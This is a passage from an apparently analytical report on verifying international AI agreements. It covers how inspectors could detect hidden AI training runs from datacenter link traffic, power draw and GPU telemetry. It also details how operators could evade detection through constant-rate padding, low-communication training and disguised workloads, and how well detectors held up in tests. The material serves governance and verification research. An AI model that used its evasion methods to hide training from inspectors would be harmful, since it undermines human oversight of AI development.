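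In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used this approach to identify language models. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, which gave 60,000 recordings. They calculated 168 features for each recording from the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. When the model was known, it also identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code, 77 percent of the time.

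The features that best distinguished models described bursts, which are uninterrupted series of packets in one direction. On prompts the classifier had not seen, burst features alone gave 94 percent accuracy, while total volume and direction gave 30 percent. The server sent each piece of text as soon as the model produced it, so message sizes depended on how the model divided its text, and the gaps between messages depended on how fast it ran. This is somewhat encouraging for inspectors, because synchronization between sites also has a distinctive pattern, even when its volume is ordinary.

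But Pouryousef and colleagues worked under much easier conditions than an inspector would. They recorded the traffic at the client, before it could mix with anyone else's, and assumed that the observer could tell where each interaction started and ended. Every recording also came from a model represented in the classifier's training data, which researchers call a closed-world setting. A link between datacenters is an open world, because it can carry traffic from programs that are missing from that data. The classifier would have to assign this traffic to one of its existing categories, and might label traffic from an unfamiliar backup system as training.

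Even within this benchmark, modest changes reduced accuracy. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after the prompts, the share of models identified correctly fell from 93 to 70 percent. They also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. In some teams a central planner assigned the work, and in others the agents communicated directly. Both kinds of team did the same tasks, but the classifier identified 83 percent of them when it was trained on teams organised in the same way and 52 percent when it was trained on the other kind.

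### Accuracy on other networks and dates

Classifiers lose much more accuracy when they are applied to another network. In *One Task to Rule Them All*, Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used traffic recorded in October 2021 on two large networks in different countries, one of which serves half a million users at Czech institutions. The task was to identify 25 online services from the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets that carried data. The best methods were right about 90 percent of the time on the Czech network, but none exceeded 35 percent on the other. One widely used method fell from 93 to 23 percent.

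Changes over time could not explain the drop, since both sets were from the same month. Akbari and colleagues had also used the same list of services and the same measurements for both networks. The remaining differences were ordinary ones, such as the networks' equipment and their users' habits. Two AI companies' links could easily differ more than that, since each company writes much of its own software and decides when to copy data.

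A classifier may also score well by learning shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data only by accident (*Bias in the Shadows*, 2026). For example, an optional timestamp field may identify mobile apps in one collection of recordings because of how the recordings were made. Packet sizes and timing can be shortcuts too.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Shortcut in Generalization*. Testers often split recordings at random into training and test sets, so traffic from the same computer can end up in both. When Yu and colleagues excluded the machines that opened the test connections from the training data, scores fell by 23 to 55 points. One classifier fell from 78 to 23 on a common test of traffic through private networks. They cite two 2025 reviews, by Wickramasinghe and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, which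 also found that common testing methods inflate scores.

Researchers could easily make a similar mistake with datacenter traffic. If they recorded training on one company's link and ordinary traffic on another's, a classifier could learn to recognise the company's routers and appear to detect training almost perfectly. Even if both kinds of traffic came from the same link, dividing the recording at random would put neighbouring minutes of one training run into both the data used to fit the classifier and the data used to test it.

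Classifiers can also become less accurate over time. According to *FlowCLIP* (2026), those that rely on addresses can fail when a service changes its addresses. Akbari and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell after updates to mobile apps or browsers, but add that some of this apparent decline may be due to inflated initial scores. AI traffic could change quickly because developers frequently release new models and change how they train them.

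Classifiers can also work outside laboratories. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) tested one on traffic from real internet providers, using packet lengths and directions. On the most difficult of four collections, accuracy was 95 percent with ten services and 83 percent with more than a hundred. On the other three, adding services lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Each test used recordings from a single period, so the results show how accurate a classifier can be on traffic similar to the traffic it was trained on.

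An inspector's task is easier in two ways. The inspector only has to decide whether pooled training is taking place, not which of a hundred services produced the traffic. Some features of synchronization can also be calculated. An uncompressed 2 TB exchange is the same size on any network, while a website's packet sizes depend on many small choices by its programmers. A detector based on calculated sizes and intervals might therefore transfer better between networks than a classifier trained only on examples, though nobody appears to have compared the two on links between datacenters.

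### The missing recordings

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, the cable carried one known workload at a time, but a link between datacenters can carry traffic from thousands of nodes at once. If each two-GPU node sends 10 kB/s of text during inference, 100,000 GPUs send 4 Gb/s. That is slightly more than the average rate for training the trillion-parameter model using DiLoCo with 500 steps between synchronizations. So training and inference rates that differ by a factor of 100,000 on one cable can be nearly equal on a shared link.

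Other traffic on the link makes this worse. The 1 MB/s threshold equals 0.008 Gb/s, while traffic from Backblaze to a single network varied by about 3 Gb/s in a quiet hour. The experiment supports monitoring close to the chips, where an inspector knows which machines share a cable. It doesn't test whether an inspector could pick out training traffic when it is mixed with other traffic, as they would have to on the interconnect.

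Testing that would require recordings from a real interconnect, labeled with what was running at both ends. An operator would have to take part, because only the operator has the job records needed to label them. The recordings should cover several months and include the traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin left out, especially checkpoints, replication and reinforcement learning. Researchers could record the size and time of each Ethernet frame between the router and the optical equipment, and check the labels against flow records from inside the sites.

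Taps on the connections between a datacenter and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the datacenter's price, according to an estimate by nacicankaya, who calls for pilot projects that start with inference alone. At 8 bytes per reading, a year of readings of traffic volume, taken every second in both directions, would fit into about 500 MB. Commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost or storage, since these readings could reveal how busy a service is or when a company is preparing a new model.

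*FlowCLIP* notes that researchers have no standard procedure for labelling encrypted traffic, so the same category can mean different things in different data sets. On an interconnect, one team might label a shared checkpoint as storage and another as pooled training. Labels should record which jobs used the data at each end, so later researchers can apply their own definitions.

The recordings should also contain pooled training by several methods, including synchronization at every step, DiLoCo at different intervals, training in fragments and pipelines. Running a large model in every possible way would be expensive, so researchers could record permitted traffic b(t) and training traffic s(t) separately and add them together to produce many mixtures whose contents are known. This should work if the link has plenty of spare capacity. On a crowded link, the two kinds of traffic would slow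 each other down, so researchers would need some real mixtures to check the artificial ones.

A useful test would keep entire links, operators and later months out of the data used to build the detector. It would also need many samples without pooled training. To show with reasonable confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent per day, researchers would need about 3,000 days of such recordings with no false alarm, for example 30 days from each of 100 links. A detector with a true rate of 0.1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 independent days without an alarm. Because the same backups recur on the same links, the days would not be fully independent, and researchers would need more of them.

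## How detection holds up when the operator tries to hide

An operator who knows an inspector is watching can change the training run, the traffic around it, or both. Seferis and Fist (2026) consider compute structuring, in which cloud customers split a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. They argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that an inspector could still detect the split runs.

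Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. These providers would know who their customers are, record each job's computation and data traffic, and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They consider the rule effective if evasion stretches the run to three years or more, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

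### The claim that disguise can only add activity

Seferis and Fist's method consists of two algorithms. One classifies individual jobs by total computation, computation per second and the data rate between servers. A job that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. They deliberately set the threshold for total computation low, suggesting 10²⁴ operations for a rule that applies from 10²⁶, so that the algorithm also detects the parts of a run that someone has split into as many as 100 jobs.

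The other algorithm sums the computation of a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued training the same model. It also sums the computation of suspicious jobs that ran in parallel if they exchanged more than a threshold amount of data, D. The regulator inspects the customer if a sum exceeds the legal limit.

Seferis and Fist would set the threshold D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of gradient updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. A 100-day run of the trillion-parameter model, with ten-second steps, has 864,000 updates. Synchronizing at every step would send 1.7 million TB in each direction. Lowering that by three orders of magnitude gives a D of about 1,700 TB, and lowering it by four gives 170 TB. DiLoCo with 500 steps between synchronizations sends about 3,500 TB over the same period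 at 2 bytes per parameter, and 860 TB at 4 bits. A threshold of 1,700 TB would therefore miss the 4-bit version, while 170 TB would catch both.

The lower threshold would also catch a lot of permitted traffic. Two nightly backups of 100 TB each exceed it, and hourly 6 TB checkpoints exceed it in little more than a day. Seferis and Fist avoid most of this problem by applying D only to jobs that already look like training. A cloud provider can do this with its own records, but an inspector who sees only an encrypted link does not know which jobs are communicating.

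They expect disguise to fail because an operator can add fake activity to a training job but cannot reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth the job needs. This is convincing for computation, since dummy work does not remove any of the real arithmetic. For bandwidth, it is true only if the operator keeps the same training method. An operator who switches from synchronizing at every step to DiLoCo sends 500 times less data without any disguise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring proposals, cites a similar warning by Ramiah and colleagues, who consider limits on networking increasingly questionable because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

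Seferis and Fist argue that even if low-communication training cut traffic 1,000-fold, it would leave frontier training runs exchanging a lot of data, and that exchanges at regular intervals form a recognisable pattern. They concede that detection would fail only if sites barely communicated during training, for example if they trained parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combined them at the end. They also doubted that low-communication training would scale, since the experiments they knew of used four servers with eight chips each. Covenant-72B and Google's experiments have since gone well beyond that scale.

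The paper contains no experiments, so its conclusion depends on these arguments. The argument about regular intervals is the weakest, because an operator can hide the timing just by adding traffic.

### Padding a link to a constant rate

Constant-rate padding fills a link with dummy data so that its visible rate never changes. If the operator wants the link to carry a rate R at all times, the equipment adds this much dummy traffic:

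d(t) = R − b(t) − s(t)

The inspector records a constant rate, x(t) = R, whether or not the link carries synchronization traffic, so no statistical method can do better than guessing, no matter how long the inspector watches. The recording shows only that training traffic cannot exceed R.

The IETF has standardised this kind of padding for IPsec, for ordinary security reasons. Under the standard, which Hopps describes in *RFC 9347*, a gateway sends packets of one fixed size at a constant rate. Filling a 400 Gb/s link with 9,000-byte packets takes about 5.6 million packets per second. Each fixed-size packet can hold several small packets, one whole packet or a piece of a larger one, and the gateway adds padding only when it has no more data to send. An older method padded every packet separately, which wasted nearly all the space when the packets were small. With the new method, headers add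 0.65 percent to the traffic at a packet size of 9,000 bytes and 4 percent at 1,500 bytes.

The larger drawback is lost capacity, because the tunnel takes up the full rate R even when there is little to send. It also doesn't slow down when the network is congested, so Hopps allows the constant-rate mode only where the user controls the whole path. An operator with its own fiber between datacenters can meet that condition.

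The IEEE's amendment to MACsec, *802.1AEdk* (2023), offers something similar. Seaman (2022) describes a "privacy channel" that regularly sends frames of a fixed size. He expects people to use it mostly on fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth, against highly motivated adversaries with considerable resources. Operators can also choose weaker protection, because the standard lets the sender balance privacy against lost efficiency and delay by controlling the size and timing of frames.

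Padding a link to a constant rate adds less relative overhead when the link is busier. If real traffic uses a fraction u of that rate, each real byte requires (1 − u)/u dummy bytes. This comes to 0.43 dummy bytes at 70 percent load, 9 at 10 percent and 99 at 1 percent. Published estimates differ widely for this reason. *NetShaper* (2023) reports that constant-rate sending had about a thousand times the overhead of its own method, but the test server always had to send at the rate needed for 1,000 clients. *An Efficient Web Traffic Defence Against Timing-Analysis Attacks* (2016) notes that the overhead falls towards zero when many users share a busy tunnel.

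Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022) built *ditto*, a padding system for links between an organisation's sites, including datacenters. A programmable switch at each site sends packets at a fixed rate in a repeating sequence of sizes and fills any gaps with dummy packets. On a 100 Gb/s link, the system carried up to 70 Gb/s of real traffic without a significant effect on throughput, packet loss or delay. At higher loads the network performs worse but the traffic stays hidden, according to APNIC's *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs* (2022). Meier and colleagues report that such links usually run below 60 percent of capacity. Google and Microsoft fill theirs almost completely, though more than half of that is background traffic.

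An operator that owns a link with spare capacity would pay little to pad it to a constant rate with dummy traffic. DiLoCo with 500 steps between synchronizations needs less than 1 percent of a 400 Gb/s link, and padding does not slow training as long as the bursts fit within the constant rate. If the operator encrypts the link at the optical layer, an outside observer already sees a constant stream, so padding would hide nothing more.

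Padding hides traffic only between the devices that add and remove it. Meier and colleagues assume the attacker cannot reach the switches or the networks inside the sites. An inspector with a tap between a site's internal network and its padding device would see the real traffic, unless the operator also disguised it there.

### Lawful reasons to pad

An agreement could ban padding on inspected links, but that would ban a recognised security measure. IEEE justified its proposed amendment on the grounds that observers can link frame sizes and timing to the applications in use and the purpose of communications, even if the data are encrypted. *MAC Privacy Linux Kernel Module*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes an implementation the laboratory is developing and lists hiding "the purpose and content of communications" among the benefits. An inspector enforcing a use-based link rule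 wants to learn that purpose.

Other organisations also recommend or support this protection. In a security control reproduced on myctrl.tools, the US standards agency NIST describes sending data in continuous, fixed or random patterns to keep outsiders from drawing intelligence from the traffic's patterns. The open-source VPN program strongSwan documents the IETF's method in *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*.

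AI companies also pad some of their traffic to protect users. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that uses the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to infer what a user is discussing with a language model. OpenAI and Microsoft have responded to this kind of attack by adding random text to vary the packet sizes. In one test, this lowered the attack's area under the precision-recall curve only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, so random padding hides much less than sending traffic at a constant rate does.

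Operators have lawful reasons to pad traffic, so an inspector could not treat padding as evidence of a violation. Banning padding would leave customers more exposed to spies and criminals who tap the same fibers. Inspection would conflict less with customers' security if the operator could keep its padding and give the inspector access to the traffic before padding is added, though the inspector would then see more of the customers' traffic.

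### Other kinds of concealment

Each sign of synchronization has some form of concealment that weakens it:

| Concealment | Signs it weakens | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronizing less often or compressing updates | Volume | Poorer learning if taken too far |
| Constant-rate padding | Volume, sizes, timing and direction | Reserved capacity |
| Irregular timing | Cadence | Later updates or idle chips |
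| Imitating permitted traffic | Sizes and direction | Extra traffic and engineering work |
| Indirect routes | Endpoints | Storage or relay capacity, and delay |

Nobody appears to have measured the burden of hiding training traffic on an interconnect. For some methods, it looks small. Streaming DiLoCo, for example, tolerates updates up to ten steps late with little loss of quality, so with ten-second steps an operator could delay each transfer by more than a minute. Imitating permitted traffic convincingly is harder, because the operator has to guess which features the inspector checks.

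### A test with a power meter

The closest quantitative test of detection against an operator who is hiding training is based on power draw rather than network traffic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether an inspector's power meter could reveal training at a facility that claims to run only inference. In conventional training, the chips draw a lot of power while they compute and about 30 percent less while they synchronize. All the chips repeat this cycle together about once per second, so it should be visible in the whole site's power draw.

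A training run's cadence drifts, because one overheated chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours. This drift makes the run harder to detect with a test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a test detected 98 percent of runs with a steady cadence but only 23 percent when the cadence varied by 0.4 cycles per second.

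They therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stand out from the rest. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

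V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L measures how far that frequency stands out, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum penalises jumps in frequency, scaled by λ. A drifting cadence scores high because a path that changes gradually can follow it. Inference can also produce strong fluctuations, but they do not line up along such a path.

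Only 1 percent of simulated recordings without the large training run score above the alarm threshold. At this threshold, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of the runs that nobody had tried to hide, even with the strongest drift. That is within 4 percentage points of the best rate any test could achieve on these simulations. The meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent.

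Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the detector and its threshold and tries eight ways of hiding. The detector still caught at least 95 percent of the five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings they tested. Inserting idle time at random hid at most 24 percent of windows, and doing so at that setting made training take 159 percent longer.

Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the tracker in most windows. One form hid 55 percent of windows, and a stronger form hid 73 percent. The chips stayed busy, so training ran at full speed, but the model learned less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues measured this effect by training a small model with 30 million parameters. The form that hid 55 percent of windows needed 267 percent more computation to reach the same loss, and the form that hid 73 percent needed 93 percent more. Tuning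 the optimizer for the 73 percent form reduced its extra computation only to 81 percent.

An operator has to stay hidden for the whole run, which contains 288 five-minute windows per day. To combine the windows, Kimpson and colleagues compare each score with 5,000 windows that contain no large training run. If p is roughly the share of these that scored at least as high, the window contributes the factor:

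e = 1 / (2√p)

A score in the top 1 percent gives a factor of 5, and a middling score gives about 0.7. The test raises an alarm when the product of all factors so far exceeds 1,000, as it would after five consecutive scores in the top 1 percent. If there is no training and the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1 percent, however long the inspector watches.

Even weak evidence, combined this way, is usually enough to detect a run. Against the strategy that hid 55 percent of windows, the test caught every run within six hours. Against the strategy that hid 73 percent, it caught 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. For nearly all the runs it missed in the first day, the product of the factors did not grow on average, so waiting longer would probably not catch them.

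These detection rates all come from simulated power data. The training part of the model uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The guarantee on false alarms also assumes independent windows, and they warn that errors at a real facility may be correlated. Ordinary batch inference or a chip's power controller can also produce a steady rhythm. The researchers did not test an energy store that charges and discharges in time with the training, which could flatten the load the meter records.

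### Disguise at the level of single chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took measurements from real hardware inside the datacenter. Once per second, they read nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to recognise AI training. On undisguised runs, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, with about 3 percent false alarms.

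An evader and a defender then took turns for five rounds, with 20 families of disguise in total. New disguises often worked at first, and some completely fooled the classifier trained only on ordinary workloads. Once retrained on a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. Against disguises left out of its training data, it averaged 92.2 percent. It caught 43 to 87 percent of the hardest ones, which an evader designed after studying the previous classifier's inner workings. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, although no test used more than eight.

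These results depend on genuine counter readings. An operator who controls the software could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Its classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

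Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises and, as in the telemetry study, left each one out of the classifier's training data when measuring how often the classifier caught it. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates to part of the model with large amounts of inference, 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent, but they had designed the rule for this disguise. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

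Both studies suggest that a detector's accuracy on ordinary workloads is a poor predictor of its accuracy against an unfamiliar disguise. Developers of a detector for links between datacenters would also have to test it against disguises they had not used to build it, and nobody appears to have done this.

### From power meters to links

The power results depend on observing many cycles. At one cycle per second, a five-minute power recording contains about 300. Sites that synchronize every 5,000 seconds take about 17 days to produce that many synchronizations on the link. A 100-day run contains about 1,700, so the inspector would get less evidence from the whole run than the power meter collects in half an hour.

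This may still be enough to catch an operator who doesn't try to hide the training, since plain DiLoCo produces large bursts. If the operator does try to hide it, the inspector could not rely on hundreds of windows to make up for a low chance of detection in each.

Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo synchronize more often, sending about 350 and 8,600 fragments a day in the earlier examples, but their traffic is harder to detect because it is much smoother. Training also takes up a far smaller share of the traffic on a link than of the power at a site. In the power simulations, the main training run used 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power, and the tracker still detected every run when Kimpson and colleagues reduced that share to 20 percent. The 4-bit version of DiLoCo, by contrast, averages 0.2 percent of the capacity of a 400 Gb/s link.

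Hiding training on a link also probably takes fewer resources than hiding it from a power meter. To hide from the meter, the operator has to disturb the computation or buy enough storage to absorb the power swings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that this storage would degrade and waste energy with every cycle. On a link, routers can smooth out the traffic with padding without touching the computation. The finding that an operator needs 93 to 267 percent more computation to hide from a power meter therefore does not apply to links.

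Padding the link would not hide power use at the two sites. Even with DiLoCo, the chips within each site synchronize at every step, so an inspector could look for the cadence of those steps with a power meter at each site. The trillion-parameter model's ten-second steps would be too slow for the published tracker, but the inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. The two meters could show that both sites are training. If each site is allowed to train its own model, the inspector would still not know whether they are training the same model.

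## Whether metadata alone could support a rule on link use

A use-based link rule permits or bars traffic on a link depending on its purpose. An inspector could enforce such a rule from metadata by running a classifier on each link's traffic and following up its alarms. Alternatively, an agreement could cap data rates so low that training across the capped links would take far too long, whatever the operator calls the traffic.

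*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let operators keep serving existing models. Inspectors would therefore have to tell training from inference. They could measure the power, heat and network traffic of declared facilities, and the treaty's technical body could restrict bandwidth between chips "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training".

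### Alarms from a classifier

A classifier places little burden on the operator. Permitted traffic flows at full speed, encryption stays on, and the inspector reads neither customers' data nor model weights. The equipment is cheap compared with a datacenter.

The biggest technical weakness is that classifiers often fail on networks other than the one they learned from. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a remedy for classifiers that use measurements such as power draw and traffic between chips. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, watch known workloads run, and record the pattern each produces. After they leave, the operator's activity would have to stay close to one of the approved patterns, which is harder than not looking like training. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and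 expect development to take less than two years.

The classifier would use only metadata from day to day, but building it would require temporary access to much more, and that access is the main burden. The inspectors would learn trade secrets, so they might have to live on site with restricted communication to their home country. They would also have to come back whenever the operator introduces a new type of workload.

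Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an inspector scores 1,000 links once a day, one of them carries hidden training, and the classifier detects it on 95 percent of days. If f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 999 × f)

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the inspector gets about ten false alarms a day, and each alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being correct. At 0.1 percent, the inspector gets one false alarm a day, and the chance rises to about 49 percent. These rates are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured them on links between datacenters. If the operator pads the link to a constant rate, a link carrying the hidden run sets off the classifier no more often than any other padded link.

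The inspector can do better by accepting a much lower chance of detection on any one day. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces daily detection to 10 percent and false alarms to 0.001 percent. The 1,000 links then produce fewer than four false alarms a year, and about 91 percent of alarms are correct. If the daily tests are independent, a 100-day training run would still have only a 0.003 percent chance of escaping detection. Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument about classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs: a serious violation would take many queries, and inspectors need to find only one.

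The days are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works on Monday will probably work on Tuesday too. It would also be hard to prove that the false-alarm rate is so low. Testers would need about 300,000 days of recordings without a false alarm, for example ten months from each of 1,000 links.

False alarms also repeat. On 1,000 links, a false alarm rate of 1 percent might come from the same ten links every day, perhaps because their operators store checkpoints at each other's sites. This is easier to handle than ten different links each day, because the inspector can visit the sites and rule out training. But an operator could later hide a training run more easily on one of these links, because the inspector would already have an innocent explanation for its alarms.

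### What an alarm should trigger

The mildest response is to ask the operator about the traffic. The draft treaty gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it. Ten questions a day would be a nuisance but manageable. However, if the operator says the traffic was a checkpoint copy, the inspector can't verify that from metadata.

An inspection could settle the matter, but Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If the 1,000 links were all in one country, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 365 false alarms a year, about 18 times that limit. The rate would have to be below about 0.005 percent for 20 inspections to cover every false alarm. Each challenge inspection also needs the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection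 of its own sites. But the draft treaty also provides for continuous verification at declared facilities, where inspectors already on site could look into many alarms without a challenge inspection.

Cutting the link is the fastest response and the hardest to justify. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, cutting a link at every alarm would interrupt backups and customer services on ten permitted links every day. The speed also matters little, because a large training run takes months. Five days spent waiting for an answer is only 5 percent of a 100-day run. It would make more sense to cut a link only after an inspection finds training or the operator refuses to be inspected.

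The inspector can use other evidence to decide which alarms deserve an inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations, including energy monitoring, whistleblowers and visits to datacenters. Wasil and colleagues argue that no single method is foolproof but that each can cover weaknesses in the others. An alarm from a link would be more convincing if power meters showed that both sites were training, or if an employee had reported a joint run.

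### Limits that make training impractical

A limit avoids false alarms because nobody has to decide what the traffic is for. Scher and Thiergart would divide a datacenter into pods, groups of chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to everything else. Each pod would be large enough to serve a model efficiently but too small to train a large model by itself.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, running on pods of 128 H100 chips, illustrates how much training and inference traffic can differ. In conventional training, each pod would process a batch in 6.2 seconds and then send and receive about 810 GB of gradients, an average of 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, the same pod would need at most 85 kB/s of incoming text, about 1.5 million times less.

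Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could make each update 100 times smaller and send it 100 times less often. The pod would then need 13.1 MB/s, still about 150 times what inference needs. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 kB/s, in each direction, which would leave some room for inference but make even the low-communication run take about 100 times as long.

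This design also protects secrets well, because inspectors could use cameras and occasional visits to check that a physical switch is in its slow position without seeing any algorithms, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take less than two years to develop and to cost little for text services. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who tested a threshold of 1 MB/s, estimate that a software version would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering. They also point out that Anthropic already uses bandwidth limits to make its model weights harder to steal, so some of that engineering could serve both purposes. However, much of the published case for these limits comes from one group. Scher co-wrote both the draft treaty and the 2024 proposal, and he supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment.

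A strict limit hampers some permitted uses. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators switch a pod to full speed periodically, for example once every 48 hours. They are unsure what to do about images and video, and suggest that many pods might handle only text while others operate under extra oversight.

The full-speed periods are a possible loophole. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying inference, cites researchers who trained separate parts of a model for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them. A rack of 100 H100s would do that much training in about four days. An operator using this method could wait for the next full-speed period to exchange weights, unless an inspector checked what was sent.

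The essay's main objection concerns reinforcement learning, which needs little communication between the chips that generate samples and the chips that train on them. An operator could generate samples on its declared chips and calculate the updates on a small hidden cluster with perhaps 5 percent of its computing power. The declared chips would occasionally need new weights, but a 3 GB part of a model could reach a rack in about eight hours at 100 kB/s. The essay concludes that bandwidth limits alone might hardly slow such training. Scher and Thiergart concede that their limits may not work if most of the computation in training becomes inference.

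### Lucid Computing's traffic shaping

Lucid Computing sets a much higher limit, 1 Gb/s in each direction for a pod of 72 GPUs, and adds a second obstacle. A router sends every incoming request to a pod chosen at random from a group of at least 100, and pods cannot contact each other directly. Machines outside the pod carry out web searches and run programs for the model. The company estimates that training a new model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long or 350 times as many GPUs. Like its traffic figures, this estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis of a system the company has not yet built.

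The estimate assumes a model with 60 trillion parameters. Training it takes at least 480 TB of memory, while a pod has about 30 TB including its slower memory. The operator would have to divide the model among at least 16 pods and pass activations from one to the next. The slowdown is then at least:

τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

- τ is the number of tokens per second that a pod could train on without the limit, about 12,000.
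- S is the number of pods that hold one copy of the model, here 16. Each token crosses the S − 1 boundaries between them twice, once in each direction.
- b is the amount of data per token at each crossing, about 8 kB after fourfold compression.
- f is the share of pods that hold the right part of the model, here 1/16. A randomly routed message reaches a useful pod only that often.
- β is the limit, 125 MB/s.

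With these values, the slowdown is about 370-fold. A run that would normally take 440 pods three months would take 10,000 pods (720,000 GPUs) about four years. Without compression, the slowdown would be about 1,500-fold.

The random router accounts for a factor of 16 in the slowdown, and an operator could remove that factor by putting pods that hold the same part of the model behind the same router. According to Lucid Computing, the slowdown could then fall to about 25-fold. The company therefore wants auditors to control which pods belong to which router and to reshuffle them regularly. The slowdown also shrinks in proportion as the limit rises, so a limit of 10 Gb/s would make it ten times smaller.

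The protection is much weaker for models that fit into a single pod. Lucid Computing excludes these models from its estimate but expects the limit and the router to prevent efficient training across many pods. That may be too optimistic. If training takes 8 bytes of memory per parameter, as the company assumes, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs 8 TB, which fits into a pod. If each pod trains its own copy with 4-bit DiLoCo and synchronizes every 500 ten-second steps, its traffic averages 0.8 Gb/s, just below the limit. Random routing hardly interferes, because every pod needs the same averaged update. The number of copies that can usefully train together would then restrict the run more than bandwidth would.

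### From pods to a whole site

It may seem that if every pod stays within a safe limit, the site's link to another datacenter must be safe too. But an inspector who watched only that link would have to allow the sum of what all the pods may send, and this grows with the size of the site:

| Limit on each group of GPUs | Per GPU | Total for 100,000 GPUs | Training of the trillion-parameter model that needs a similar rate |
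|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s per 128 GPUs | 0.008 Mb/s | 0.8 Gb/s | DiLoCo, 500 steps, 4 bits (0.8 Gb/s) |
| 1 MB/s per 2 GPUs | 4 Mb/s | 400 Gb/s | Pipeline across two sites (420 Gb/s) |
| 1 Gb/s per 72 GPUs | 14 Mb/s | 1.4 Tb/s | Synchronizing at every step (1.6 Tb/s) |

Lucid Computing's limit (last row) permits a total close to what two sites need for conventional training with synchronization at every step. Even the total under Scher and Thiergart's limit (first row) is about enough for 4-bit DiLoCo.

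The totals are misleading because inference traffic grows with the number of GPUs, while two sites that first add up their own gradients exchange only one copy. Adding them up requires fast connections between pods; without them, every pod has to send its own copy. Sending one copy of the trillion-parameter model's 2 TB gradient at 1 Gb/s takes 4.4 hours, compared with ten seconds for a training step.

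The rule therefore depends mostly on the barriers between pods, which are inside the site, where an inspector at the external link can't see them. One undeclared network inside the building could let the pods combine their gradients and send the result over the external link at a permitted rate. To prevent this, Lucid Computing would use cameras, locked enclosures and spot inspections, and would check servers for hidden wireless equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The network measurements reveal little, but they are reliable only if inspectors have extensive physical access.

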